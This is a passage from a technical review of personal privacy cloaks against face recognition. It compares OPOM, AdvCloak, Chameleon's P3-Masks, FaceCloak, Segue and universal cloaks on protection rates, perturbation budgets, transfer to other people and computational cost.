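Here $J$ is the total distance, and the clip function enforces the pixel limit. The update works like the one for error-minimising noise, except that it increases $J$ instead of reducing a loss, and every pixel moves by one full brightness step. Because the vectors have moved, the program then finds the nearest points of the region again and repeats the update. It starts from a random pattern and runs for 16 rounds, just enough to move a pixel from −8 to 8.

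Darkening the pixel in the example helps protect the second photo but weakens the protection of the first. Personal cloaks probably protect less well than per-photo cloaks mainly because of this conflict, which doesn't arise when each photo has its own cloak.

### Cloaked queries and a clean gallery

Zhong and Deng cloaked the query photos and left the gallery photos uncloaked, because a recognition service may already hold a user's old pictures. This is like someone copying a new, cloaked picture from Alice's profile and using it to search for older ones. The experiment doesn't test poisoned training, because no network was trained on cloaked photos. It also doesn't test uncloaked queries, such as a picture from a street camera.

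The results may still carry over to a cloaked gallery, because the distance between a cloaked and a clean photo of Alice is the same whichever is the query. However, for the cloak to hide her, strangers' photos have to be closer to the query than her own photo is, and the query is now her clean photo instead of her cloaked one. Wang and colleagues later found that OPOM did well in both arrangements as long as only one side was cloaked.

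The main test used Privacy-Commons, a set of 500 ordinary people from a large public collection. Zhong and Deng computed each person's cloak from at most ten photos and tested it on five others. For each query, the gallery held one clean photo of the right person and 10,000 photos of strangers. A second set, Privacy-Celebrities, had 500 celebrities with ten test photos each, and 13,233 photos of strangers.

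Researchers often name an extractor after the loss function used to train it, such as Softmax, CosFace or ArcFace. With a Softmax extractor as the surrogate and an ArcFace extractor doing the recognition, the top-1 protection rate on Privacy-Commons was 72.3 percent for single points, 73.0 for the affine hull, 76.9 for the class centre and 78.0 for the convex hull. The convex hull also had the highest rate with the other surrogates and on the celebrity photos.

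Zhong and Deng's explanation is similar to the one the example suggests. Using a single point ignores the other photos, and the affine hull is too loose. The class centre gives every photo the same weight, whereas the convex hull lets each cloaked photo move away from the mixture of originals it most resembles. That seems right, but replacing the class centre with the convex hull adds only about one point. Most of the gain comes from comparing each cloaked photo with Alice's other photos at all. Adding up the distances between all pairs of photos also reached 76.9 percent.

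The ranking became less clear when Zhong and Deng added two known methods for improving transfer, one that carries over momentum from earlier steps and one that randomly switches off parts of the surrogate. For the same pair of extractors, all four versions scored between 80.2 and 81.2 percent. With an ArcFace surrogate, the affine hull was slightly ahead, at 91.0 percent against 90.7 for the convex hull. The exact shape of the region seems to matter less when the search is better.

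### Photos unlike the ones supplied

OPOM's protection tends to fail on photos that clearly differ from the ones the user supplied. Zhong and Deng name large changes of pose, different lighting and occlusion, where something covers part of the face. Snapshots vary in all these ways. Zhong and Deng illustrate the failures with selected pictures and don't report how often each kind occurs.

Part of the cause may be that the pattern is a fixed grid of pixels. Wang and colleagues point out that it is made for a face looking at the camera. When Alice turns her head, changes meant for her nose land on her cheek. The convex hull may also contribute. If she supplied only frontal portraits, her profile shots probably have vectors outside the region that the cloak was meant to move her photos out of.

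A cloak can still work when photos vary somewhat, though. Zhong and Deng computed cloaks for the actors Benedict Cumberbatch and Martin Freeman from web photos and added them to frames of the television series *Sherlock*, where hair, makeup and lighting could differ. The cloaked frames became much less similar to a reference vector averaged from ten other web photos of the actor. About 15 photos were enough for a good result. The experiment measured average similarity and didn't search a gallery, so it gives no protection rate.

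### Averaging the output of a generator

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCloak*, replaced the search for each person with a network trained in advance. This network, the generator, takes a face photo and outputs a cloak for it. The user downloads the generator, runs about ten photos through it and averages the results:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(x_i)$$

Averaging ten per-photo cloaks wouldn't normally produce a good personal cloak, because details that suit only one photo partly cancel and what remains may be weak. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the generator in two stages.

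In the first stage, the generator was trained on 50,000 photos from WebFace to make a separate cloak for each. The training rewards a large shift in the features and penalises strong pixel changes. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell cloaked photos from originals. The generator has to produce cloaks that the discriminator fails to detect, which pushes it towards natural-looking pictures.

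The second stage used 3,000 people with 16 photos each. The program averaged the 16 outputs for each person and added the average to all 16 photos. It then adjusted the generator according to how well this shared cloak worked, so the generator learned to produce cloaks that remain useful after averaging. Liu and colleagues defined a person's region in the same ways as OPOM.

Liu and colleagues repeated OPOM's test, again with cloaked queries and a clean gallery, so the results show protection against matching by an already trained extractor. With an ArcFace surrogate, AdvCloak's average top-1 protection rate on Privacy-Commons over six extractors was 78.4 percent with single points and 79.8 percent with the convex hull. Averaging the outputs of an older per-photo generator gave 73.3 percent. The two generators differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that training for the average helps.

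The class centre also scored 79.8 percent here, and with a Softmax surrogate it scored 81.7 percent to the convex hull's 80.6. This is another reason not to overstate the convex hull's lead in OPOM.

Liu and colleagues report 71.3 percent for OPOM with the convex hull and an ArcFace surrogate, while the original paper's figures for the same combination average 76.5 percent. The likely reason is a tighter limit on cloak strength. For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues scaled every cloak to an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes) of 1,200. On a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size, a cloak that used the full 8 steps everywhere would have a norm of about 1,550, so OPOM's cloaks probably had to be weakened.

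Comparing cloaks at equal overall strength is reasonable, but it does not hold them to the same limit on each pixel. AdvCloak can change a few pixels by more than 8 steps if it changes others by less. Its 8.5-point lead over OPOM might be smaller if the budget were measured another way.

### About a hundred photos, or one

Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, returned to a search for each person, but with far more photos. They call their system Chameleon and its pattern a P3-Mask. For each photo $x$, the program tries to reduce

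$$-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{F\in T}\mathrm{angle}\big(F(x),\,F(x-\delta)\big)+\lambda\max\Big[\frac{1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\,x-\delta)}{2}-\omega,\ 0\Big]$$

The first term rewards a large angle between the feature vectors of the original and the cloaked photo, averaged over a team $T$ of surrogate extractors. The second limits visible change the way Fawkes does, with a penalty that starts when the structural dissimilarity (the fraction in the formula) exceeds $\omega$. Chow and colleagues set $\omega$ to 0.03, more than four times the Fawkes budget, and also limit the change in each pixel to about 16 brightness steps.

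The program goes through the photos four at a time, averages their gradients, and updates the shared pattern by the sign of that average. Like LowKey, it also crops and resizes the faces during the search. It only moves each photo away from its own original, without using a hull or class centre. This rule did worst in OPOM, but it is probably good enough here because the program had between 78 and 113 photos of each person, while OPOM had ten.

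Chow and colleagues cloaked the gallery photos and left the query photos clean, the reverse of OPOM's test. This is closer to the situation of someone who posts photos and later walks past a camera. They used ten celebrities as the users and added 48,368 photos of other people. The extractors were already trained, so this experiment also tested protection against matching. The protection rate was 100 percent on the two surrogates, and the averages on six other extractors ranged from 90.65 to 97.42 percent. Each celebrity had only 11 to 16 query photos. The lowest individual result, 72.73 percent, means the system failed to recognize one actress in 8 of 11 photos.

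This is fairly strong evidence that one pattern can cover unseen photos. The gallery contained 22 to 32 pictures of each celebrity that the program hadn't used to compute the cloak. The system also used a nearest-photo search, which seems a harder test for a cloak than a fitted classifier.

Chow and colleagues also compared P3-Masks with OPOM at the same pixel limit and found OPOM's changes more visible. Structural similarity was 0.95 for P3-Masks and 0.88 for OPOM, which has no penalty for visible change apart from the pixel limit. They report that ordinary cropping and resizing could reduce OPOM's protection rate by 33 percent.

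When all of a person's photos share one pattern, anyone who knows it can add it back and recover the original face. Chow and colleagues present this as a feature, because a user can give the pattern to a trusted service that tags photos. For one celebrity, adding back the right pattern restored recognition to 100 percent on all eight extractors, while another person's pattern did not. But a leaked pattern could expose every photo cloaked with it.

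Someone who worries about privacy may be reluctant to supply a hundred photos, or even ten, particularly if a remote server does the computing. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, a system that needs only one. FaceCloak computes the photo's feature vector and passes it to Arc2Face, an image generator that produces new faces from such vectors. Arc2Face makes eight synthetic pictures of what should be the same person, with different poses, expressions, lighting and clothes. FaceCloak then computes one pattern for all eight.

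It doesn't model the person's region either. It picks two photos of other people as anchors: $g^+$, whose features are nearest to the user's, and $g^-$, whose features are farthest away. The pattern $\delta$ should solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big\|\Phi(s_i+\delta)-\Phi(g^-)\big\|-\big\|\Phi(s_i+\delta)-\Phi(g^+)\big\|\Big)$$

where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the synthetic pictures. The first distance shrinks as the cloaked pictures approach the distant stranger, much as in Fawkes, and the second grows as they leave the user's lookalike. The search takes ten rounds.

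Synthetic pictures appear to work nearly as well as real photos. Yahn and colleagues compared cloaks made from eight of each. Real photos worked slightly better when the surrogate was also the recognition system's extractor, but no better on five other extractors. Going from two synthetic pictures to eight raised average protection from 68.8 to 75.0 percent, and using up to 64 added little. Variety among the pictures might help, given OPOM's failures with turned heads and odd lighting, but the experiment changed only the number of pictures.

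### How much of FaceCloak's lead comes from its budget?

Yahn and colleagues report that FaceCloak gives higher average protection than all 11 other methods they compared, which make either one cloak per person or one for everyone. On Privacy-Commons, FaceCloak's average top-1 protection rates are 85.4, 86.7 and 88.3 percent with ArcFace, CosFace and Softmax surrogates, while AdvCloak's best averages are 79.8, 76.8 and 81.7 percent. The cloak is again on the query photo, so the comparison measures protection against matching by extractors that are already trained.

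Yahn and colleagues state a limit of 8 of 255 brightness steps, chosen for fairness to earlier work, but the budgets are not equal. FaceCloak allows up to 32 steps in areas with fine texture, where noise is harder to see, and in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, which Yahn and colleagues expect to matter most for recognition. A learned map also strengthens the noise at some pixels and weakens it at others, but it doesn't raise the limit.

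The paper's ablation tests the components by adding them one at a time. Without any of them, average protection on Privacy-Commons is 76.6 percent. Adding the boxes raises it to 85.8, then the learned map raises it to 86.6 and the texture rule to 86.8. The boxes therefore account for 9.2 of the 10.2 points gained.

The ablation's final figure, 86.8 percent, is also the mean of FaceCloak's three averages in the main comparison, so the ablation apparently covers all three surrogates. The corresponding mean is 74.8 percent for OPOM with the convex hull (calculated from its original paper) and 79.4 percent for AdvCloak with the class centre. At OPOM's pixel limit, FaceCloak therefore slightly outperforms OPOM but falls behind AdvCloak. This is still useful because FaceCloak needs one real photo instead of ten, but it is a much smaller claim than beating every earlier method.

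The OPOM figures in the comparison are also wrong in places. Yahn and colleagues say that they took earlier results from the original papers. The numbers they list for OPOM with an ArcFace surrogate are the ones Zhong and Deng printed for Softmax. Those for CosFace and Softmax match the reruns by Liu and colleagues, who had scaled the cloaks to a norm of 1,200. The averages for the convex hull make the mix-up visible:

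| Surrogate | OPOM as reported by Zhong and Deng | OPOM as rerun by Liu and colleagues | OPOM as listed by Yahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 76.5 | 71.3 | 74.2 |
| CosFace | 73.7 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Softmax | 74.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

*Average top-1 protection rate in percent over six extractors, Privacy-Commons.*

With the correct ArcFace figures, FaceCloak still leads on average, but one individual result changes. Against an extractor called SFace, OPOM reached 82.7 percent and FaceCloak reached 80.5 percent, despite FaceCloak's larger budget.

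The comparison's Inception-ResNet column looks odd. That network was the hardest of the six extractors for OPOM to fool, at 63.2 percent with an ArcFace surrogate, yet FaceCloak has its highest rate there, 96.9 percent. The two teams may have used different versions of the network. Without that column, FaceCloak's lead over AdvCloak with an ArcFace surrogate shrinks from 5.6 points to 3.2. In the test with eight synthetic pictures, which apparently didn't use the larger budget, FaceCloak averaged only 71.8 percent on the other five extractors. OPOM's original figures for those five average 77 to 79 percent, depending on the surrogate.

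FaceCloak's test was harder in one respect, because its cloaks had to avoid several correct matches. Yahn and colleagues put all the user's other test photos into the gallery, while Zhong and Deng put in one at a time. Another difference may have helped FaceCloak. The paper describes the two anchors as photos from the gallery and uses the same symbol for the gallery that the recognition system searches. If these were the same photos, the program steered each cloak towards a stranger who was sure to be there as a wrong match, which a real user couldn't arrange.

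The celebrity results are harder to interpret. In the main comparison, FaceCloak averages about 81 percent for all three surrogates, while AdvCloak's best averages range from 64.5 to 67.8 percent. FaceCloak's figures match the ablation's result without the larger budget (81.0) rather than its result for the full system (87.5), which suggests they were obtained with a limit of 8 steps. If so, FaceCloak leads by more than 13 points on celebrities under that limit, although it trails AdvCloak on ordinary people under the same limit.

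A difference in the photos could explain this. Yahn and colleagues selected their own 500 celebrities and used five test photos of each, instead of the ten in the original set. OPOM and AdvCloak protected celebrities much less well than ordinary people, while FaceCloak without the extra budget protected celebrities better. That reversal suggests the new celebrity set is easier, but only a test of all three methods on the same photos could show whether it is.

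## Why does each person need a separate cloak?

A personal cloak must be computed separately for each person, while a universal cloak needs no photo of the user. Whether this separate computation is necessary depends on how the cloak causes errors. A cloak that moves feature vectors can also protect other people, but usually not as well as it protects the person whose photos were used to make it. Shortcut noise should stop working if everyone uses the same pattern, but each person's pattern doesn't have to be based on their face.

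### A good direction for Alice can be a bad one for Bob

Suppose again that an extractor gives two numbers per photo. Alice's photos lie between (0, 0) and (4, 0), depending on her expression, and Bob's lie between (10, 0) and (10, 4). A cloak within the budget can move vectors by 3 in any direction. Assume for now that it moves everyone's vectors in the same way.

The best cloak for Alice moves her photos straight up, so they all end up 3 units away from her region. If Bob borrows it, his photo at (10, 0) moves to (10, 3), which is still inside his region and only 1 unit away from his picture at (10, 4). Bob needs a cloak that moves his photos sideways, but that cloak would leave some of Alice's photos inside her region.

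A diagonal cloak is a compromise that moves every photo about 2.1 up and 2.1 to the right, so each photo ends up at least 2.1 from its owner's region. Whether that distance is enough depends on how close the nearest stranger is.

A third person whose photos spread along the same diagonal would spoil this compromise. With 512 numbers instead of two, though, a direction that moves many people out of their regions at once is much more likely to exist, which is probably why universal cloaks work at all. But a real pattern moves different people's vectors in different directions, so a good compromise is harder to find.

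Fawkes and FaceCloak depend even more directly on the user's position, because they choose a stranger whose features are far from the user's own. A stranger who is far from Alice may be Bob's lookalike, and shifting Bob's features towards that stranger's will hardly change them.

The objective of a personal cloak does not require it to fail on other people. Zhong and Deng discuss an earlier type of attack that makes a network fail on chosen classes while keeping the other classes recognisable. They consider it unsuitable for privacy because keeping the others recognisable reduces protection for the chosen ones.

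### One cloak for 500 people

Zhong and Deng compared personal cloaks with a universal one, FI-UAP-all, a single pattern computed from up to ten sample photos of each of the 500 people in a test set. Like the simplest personal cloak in their study, it moves each photo away from its own original and has a limit of 8 brightness steps. They again cloaked only the query photos, so the results show protection against matching by extractors that were already trained.

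In tests on photos of ordinary people in Privacy-Commons, with ArcFace as the surrogate, the universal cloak had a top-1 protection rate of 60.5 percent against another ArcFace extractor, and OPOM's convex-hull version reached 86.5 percent. Against Inception-ResNet, the rates were 26.6 percent for the universal cloak and 63.2 percent for OPOM's.

Part of this gap comes from the convex hull, which the universal cloak doesn't use. Comparing it with the personal cloak that follows the same single-point rule isolates the effect of fitting the pattern to one person:

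| Photos | Surrogate | Universal cloak | Personal cloak, same rule | Personal cloak, convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-Commons | ArcFace | 46.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| Privacy-Commons | CosFace | 50.0 | 67.1 | 73.7 |
| Privacy-Commons | Softmax | 43.5 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| Privacy-Celebrities | ArcFace | 50.4 | 51.3 | 59.2 |
| Privacy-Celebrities | CosFace | 49.3 | 50.5 | 57.9 |
| Privacy-Celebrities | Softmax | 44.3 | 52.3 | 59.8 |

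*Average top-1 protection rate in percent over six extractors, calculated from the results of Zhong and Deng.*

Fitting the pattern to one person adds 17 to 25 points for ordinary people. For celebrities, it adds only about one point with two of the three surrogates, and most of the remaining lead comes from the convex hull.

The universal cloak beat the convex hull in only two of 36 top-1 comparisons. Both were on celebrity photos with a MobileNet extractor doing the recognition. The universal cloak protected 58.8 percent of queries, against 57.5 percent for the convex hull, with an ArcFace surrogate, and 55.7 percent against 53.0 percent with a CosFace surrogate.

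A likely reason is the amount of data. A personal cloak is made from ten photos at most, and it may depend on details of those photos and of the surrogate. The universal pattern is made from thousands of photos, so it can't depend on such details as much. This difference would matter more for celebrities if their photos vary more than ordinary people's. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

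The test also favoured the universal cloak, because the program had sample photos of everyone it later protected. A pattern that ships with an app would have to work on people whose photos the program never had. It might protect them less often, although a pattern made to suit 500 people may work almost as well on someone new.

Universal cloaks appear to do worse than this in other published comparisons. Yahn and colleagues list average protection rates of 5.0 percent for GD-UAP and 25.3 percent for GAP, compared with 85.4 percent for FaceCloak. But GD-UAP is designed to maximize activity in every layer of the network, and its objective has no term for moving a face away from its own features. Zhong and Deng also computed it separately from each person's photos, so its low score is not evidence against sharing a pattern between people.

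GAP produces one pattern for everybody. But its 25.3 percent figure comes from the same mix-up of surrogates that affected the OPOM figures, and its average in Zhong and Deng's ArcFace results is 43.4 percent. Liu and colleagues got 27.6 percent for GAP after scaling all cloaks to the same overall strength. Universal cloaks do worse than personal ones in each of these comparisons, but how much worse depends heavily on the method and the perturbation budget.

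### Alice's cloak on Bob's photos

Zhong and Deng compared personal cloaks with universal ones, which are made for everybody. That comparison doesn't directly show how well Alice's cloak would protect Bob. They had cloaks for 1,000 people and could have tested this with little extra effort by swapping them.

Chow and colleagues report that a P3-Mask protects only photos of the person it belongs to. Like their other results, this is evidence about matching by extractors that are already trained.

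The OPOM results also suggest a rough upper limit on how well borrowed cloaks work. On the surrogate and the sample photos, the best universal pattern is the one that moves all 500 people's photos farthest on average. Alice's cloak was one of the candidate patterns, so it can't move them farther on average. If the same ranking holds on other extractors, a borrowed cloak would protect fewer than about half of the queries on Privacy-Commons. This is only an estimate, because the ranking is guaranteed only for distances on the surrogate, and only if the search found the best pattern.

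Shortcut noise, by contrast, still works when it is moved to different people. In *Segue*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed error-minimising noise for ten people from WebFace and added it to the photos of ten different people. A network trained from scratch on the altered photos recognised 14.5 percent of the new people's clean photos, compared with 12.5 percent when the noise stayed on the people it came from. Guessing would give 10 percent, and training on clean photos of the original ten gave 75 percent.

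The noise also worked on ten people from another collection, VGGFace2, where accuracy was 21.5 percent. It worked less well on ten people from CelebA, where accuracy was 44 percent, but the network had only about 20 training photos per person there instead of 130. These tests of protection against training show that noise made for one set of people can protect another, as long as it still distinguishes the new people from one another.

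### When everyone carries the same noise

An example with two people and two noise patterns, P and Q, shows why the noise has to differ from person to person. Suppose someone trains a network to tell Alice and Bob apart, using the same number of photos of each.

| Alice's training photos | Bob's training photos | Loss from using the pattern alone | Likely result for a clean photo of Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
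| P | Q | 0 | unpredictable, since neither pattern is there |
| P | P | 0.69 | Alice |
| P | no pattern | 0 | Bob |

The first row is the usual per-class noise, where the rule "P means Alice, Q means Bob" gets every training label right.

In the second row, P is in every photo, so a network that used only P could do no better than guess. It would give each name a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The network can reduce this loss only by learning the faces, so P no longer acts as a shortcut.

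A pattern shared by everyone might still do some harm, because every training photo would contain it and test photos would not. But a network can easily learn to ignore a constant pattern, and any harm would come from that difference, not from a false link between the pattern and a name.

The third row covers the case where only Alice uses noise. Any pattern then works, even one made for a stranger, because the presence of noise is enough to identify her.

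A pattern shared by a group still helps identify its members. With 10,575 equally common names, guessing gives a loss of ln 10,575, or about 9.3. If 50 people share one pattern, it narrows the choice to their 50 names and reduces the loss to ln 50, or about 3.9. The network then has to use faces to tell the 50 apart. How well a shared pattern would protect them is an open question. Huang and colleagues tested patterns that differ between classes, but never one pattern shared by all classes.

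To test whether a network connects a pattern with a label, the researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with one noise pattern per class, then added one class's pattern to clean test pictures of other classes. When at least 80 percent of the training pictures carried noise, the networks gave the added pattern's label in about three quarters of cases. In the face-recognition example, adding Alice's pattern to a photo of Bob would make the network return "Alice".

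Results on ImageNet also fit the argument. When Fowl and colleagues let the search for their poisons pick any wrong label, a new network trained on the altered pictures still reached 36.6 percent accuracy on clean ones. Accuracy fell to 1.5 percent when they gave each of the 1,000 classes its own wrong class to imitate. They hypothesize that the unrestricted search pushes many classes towards the same few wrong labels, so the added features provide little information about the correct label and the network ignores them. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, both versions worked about equally well.

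The patterns have to differ between classes, but they don't have to be tailored to the pictures they're added to, so even random per-class patterns have some effect. Huang and colleagues also computed patterns for ImageNet classes and added them to CIFAR-10 pictures, with the zebra pattern on horses and the ox pattern on deer. A model trained on these pictures had an accuracy of around 10 percent on clean ones, which is chance.

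### Segue and people outside its training set

Zhang and colleagues built a generator, Segue, on this principle. It takes a photo and the number assigned to the person in it, and outputs noise for that photo. The number is written as a 16-digit binary code, so person 5 is 0000000000000101. This allows for 65,536 people, and a longer code would allow for more.

Training alternates between a surrogate network $f$ and the generator $G$. The surrogate spends one pass through the data learning to name the noisy photos. The generator then spends four passes learning to make that task easier:

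$$\min_G\ L\big(f(x+G(x,y)),\,y\big)+0.001\,\|G(x,y)\|_2$$

Here $y$ is the person's number and $L$ is the usual training loss. The second term keeps the noise small, and the noise is also capped at 8 brightness steps. During training, the program blurs, flips and otherwise distorts the noisy photos so that the noise still works after such changes.

Every photo gets its own noise, but the code gives all of Alice's photos something in common. If the photos are unlabelled, the program can group them by similar features and use the group numbers as labels. Zhang and colleagues found that noise made with true labels transferred much better to other datasets.

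*Unlearnable Faces* criticises Segue on this point. According to Oh and colleagues, a generator that depends on a person's label can't cover people absent from its training set. They tested Segue on 25 such people, giving each the label of the most similar person in the generator's training set. The trainer's network reached about 72 percent accuracy on clean photos, almost the same as without protection. In another test with true labels, its accuracy was only 3.4 percent.

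The first two tests also differed in how the photos were prepared, so we can't conclude from them that Segue works for known people and fails for new ones. In the first, the trainer cropped small faces out of larger scenes and resized them, while the second used whole face photos at full resolution. A third test used true labels and resizing, but no small faces in scenes, and the trainer reached 21.2 percent.

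| Label given to Segue | What the trainer did to the photos | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with Segue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar known person | cropped a small face from a scene, resized it | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| True label | resized a face photo | 75.3 | 21.2 |
| True label | nothing | 70.0 | 3.4 |

*Trainer's accuracy on clean photos in percent, from Oh and colleagues. The networks were trained from scratch.*

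Oh and colleagues describe the people in all three tests as unseen, but they also call the true-label tests a case of known users. It is therefore unclear how well the 21.2 and 3.4 percent figures apply to new people.

The original Segue experiments are clearer. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on ten people and used it, with true labels, on ten others. The trainer's accuracy was 11.5 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the original ten. On a set of 50 people, accuracy was 13.5 percent, compared with 2.5 percent when the generator had trained on that set. This gap may be larger because the codes for numbers up to 50 use binary digits that never changed while the generator trained on ten people.

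So Segue can protect new people if each has a consistent number of their own. Using the label of the most similar known person doesn't guarantee that, because two users who resemble the same person would get the same number. A service could instead give every user a new number, which doesn't have to match anything in the trainer's files. It's unclear whether the generator would still produce distinct noise for thousands of users, because the largest test had 50.

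### What makes a new computation necessary?

"One cloak per person" can hide quite different amounts of work. A new user and a new photo have different effects depending on the method:

| Method | When a new person joins | When that person takes a new photo |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, LowKey | nothing to prepare | new search |
| OPOM, P3-Mask, FaceCloak | new search | add the stored pattern |
| AdvCloak | run the shared generator on about ten photos | add the stored pattern |
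| Segue | assign a number | run the shared generator |
| Universal cloak | nothing to prepare | add the shared pattern |

LPID, the method Oh and colleagues propose, starts a new search for every album. They correctly say that it protects people it has never processed before, but it does so only by computing the noise from those people's photos. Segue, by contrast, succeeded on ten new people without any change to its generator.

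If Alice protects a new album separately from an old one, the trainer may end up with two kinds of noise under her name. Huang and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by making two patterns for every class and adding one of them at random to each picture. The trainer's accuracy rose from 16.4 to 25.4 percent, so most of the protection remained.

A second pattern can even help when personal cloaks work by moving features. Zhong and Deng found that, with ArcFace as both surrogate and recognition system, top-1 protection fell from 86.5 to 24.5 percent when the gallery already contained photos with the same cloak as the query. They then computed five cloaks per person, designed to push photos away from each other as well as from the originals. Protection against differently cloaked gallery photos was 89.9 percent, but protection against clean ones fell to 78.2 percent. Someone who posts for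 years may therefore want several cloaks, even though each would protect somewhat less well against clean photos than a single cloak would.

A new extractor can weaken cloaks on photos that are already online. Alice can compute a new cloak for future photos, but she can't change the copies that a scraper has stored.

### What people can share

Much of a cloaking system doesn't depend on who uses it. Everyone can use the same surrogate extractors and the same generator. AdvCloak's generator, for instance, makes cloaks for people it wasn't trained on, without needing their names. The method for making cloaks resist resizing can also largely be shared, because Oh and colleagues include the trainer's cropping and resizing in the search for a cloak, and these steps are the same for every face.

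The finished pattern is harder to share. Noise that targets training must be different for each person, but a random generator or a list of numbers could supply it without any photos of them. Cloaks that move features can be shared, but they then protect less well. In OPOM's test, sharing reduced protection by about 17 to 25 points for ordinary people and by much less for celebrities.

Separate cloaks are also more secure. Anyone can extract a universal pattern from the app that contains it and subtract it from every user's photos, whereas a leaked personal cloak exposes only one person's photos.

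## What does it cost to make cloaks person by person?

A personal cloak takes seconds to compute, and adding it to a photo takes almost no time. A per-photo cloak needs a new search for every picture, which can take hours for a large collection. But personal cloaks protect less well, and they also require photos, trust and upkeep from users.

### Counting the work

A cloak search consists mostly of repeatedly computing how each pixel affects the extractor's output. Counting these gradient computations lets us compare methods that researchers ran on different machines.

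Shan and colleagues ran the Fawkes search for 1,000 steps per photo on one surrogate, so each photo takes 1,000 gradient computations. LowKey takes 50 steps, but each step uses four surrogates on both a sharp and a blurred copy of the photo, for a total of 400 computations per photo. OPOM takes 16 steps over at most ten photos, or at most 160 computations per person. FaceCloak takes ten steps over eight synthetic pictures, or 80 computations, plus the work of generating the pictures.

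| Method | 10 photos | 100 photos | 1,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| LowKey | 4,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| OPOM | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| FaceCloak, without picture generation | 80 | 80 | 80 |

*Gradient computations needed to cloak one person's photos.*

For $P$ people who each post $N$ photos, a search with $T$ steps on $m$ surrogates takes

$$W_{\text{photo}}=P\,N\,T\,m\qquad\text{or}\qquad W_{\text{person}}=P\,n\,T\,m$$

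where $n$ is the number of sample photos behind each personal cloak. Both totals grow with the number of people and surrogates, but only the first grows with the number of photos posted. If 100,000 people post 1,000 photos each, Fawkes needs 100 billion gradient computations and OPOM needs 16 million.

Extra surrogates can cancel much of this saving. In the main Protego experiment, Wang and colleagues used nine surrogates and, for the actor Bradley Cooper, 69 sample photos. One pass through those photos takes 621 gradient computations, almost four times OPOM's total, and the search makes repeated updates. With three surrogates, which they also tested, each pass would take 207.

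A universal cloak doesn't necessarily take less computation to create than individual cloaks. The one that Zhong and Deng made for 500 people took up to 80,000 gradient computations, the same as 500 separate OPOM cloaks. It saves computation only when people beyond those 500 use it, because they can apply the same pattern without any new computation.

Cutting the number of steps is a poor way to save work. Yahn and colleagues varied the steps and the pictures separately in FaceCloak and measured average top-1 protection, with cloaked queries and extractors that were already trained:

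| Synthetic pictures | Steps | Gradient computations | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 37.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 68.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 75.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 128 | 74.3 |
| 64 | 10 | 640 | 75.8 |

With about 20 gradient computations, using two pictures and ten steps gives far better protection than using eight pictures and two steps. One reason is that each step can change a pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, so two steps can change it by at most 4/255, half of the 8/255 allowed.

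### How long 1,000 photos take

Zhong and Deng timed three per-photo methods, FIM (a step-by-step search that pushes a photo's features away from the original), LowKey, and a version of a privacy filter called APF. Averaged over 100 photos, the methods took 1.65, 2.35 and 3.50 seconds per photo on a GPU, a processor suited to running neural networks, and 6.69, 10.88 and 41.20 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU). Once a personal cloak is finished, Zhong and Deng count the generation time for a new photo as zero.

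Liu and colleagues report that it takes 2.81 seconds to make one OPOM cloak and 0.05 seconds to make one AdvCloak cloak, which comes from a generator trained in advance. In their tests, AdvFaces, a generator that makes a separate cloak for each photo, took 0.01 seconds per photo.

| Method | Once per person | Each photo | Total for 1,000 photos | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIM | none | 1.65 s | 28 minutes | GPU, model not named |
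| LowKey | none | 2.35 s | 39 minutes | GPU, model not named |
| APF version | none | 3.50 s | 58 minutes | GPU, model not named |
| Released Fawkes program | none | about 60 s | about 17 hours | CPU, model not named |
| AdvFaces | none | 0.01 s | 10 seconds | not named |
| OPOM | 2.81 s | about 0 | 3 seconds | not named |
| AdvCloak | 0.05 s | about 0 | under 1 second | not named |
| Protego | not reported | 0.093 s | 93 seconds plus preparation | Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU |

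*Times from Zhong and Deng, Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and, for Fawkes, its instructions in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Totals calculated from them.*

On the CPU, Zhong and Deng's three methods would need about 1.9, 3.0 and 11.4 hours for the same 1,000 photos.

A personal cloak repays its initial cost once the number of photos exceeds

$$N^{*}=\frac{t_{\text{person}}}{t_{\text{photo}}}$$

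where $t_{\text{person}}$ is the time to make it and $t_{\text{photo}}$ is the time a per-photo method spends on one picture. OPOM beats FIM when $N$ exceeds 2.81 / 1.65, or 1.7, so it is ahead from the second photo. The same is true against LowKey, and against the APF version OPOM is ahead from the first. AdvCloak needs six photos to beat AdvFaces, but by then the difference is a hundredth of a second.

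The sum is approximate because the times may come from different machines. Liu and colleagues give the same times for FIM and LowKey as Zhong and Deng, to the hundredth of a second, so they probably copied those figures. They also give 2.81 seconds for both OPOM with the convex hull and the simplest single-point version, so either finding the nearest point of the hull for every photo at every step is very quick, or they left it out.

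Zhong and Deng's time for LowKey may be too low. They based their timings on one network design, ResNet-50, which suggests that they ran LowKey with one surrogate instead of four. LowKey would then have made 100 gradient computations at 0.024 seconds each, close to the 0.018 seconds implied by OPOM's time. With all four surrogates, it would need about 9 seconds per photo, or 2.6 hours for 1,000 photos. At a similar speed, the 1,000 steps of Fawkes would take about 20 seconds per photo. Wang and colleagues write that per-photo searches can take minutes even on a GPU, which is plausible for a long search on several surrogates.

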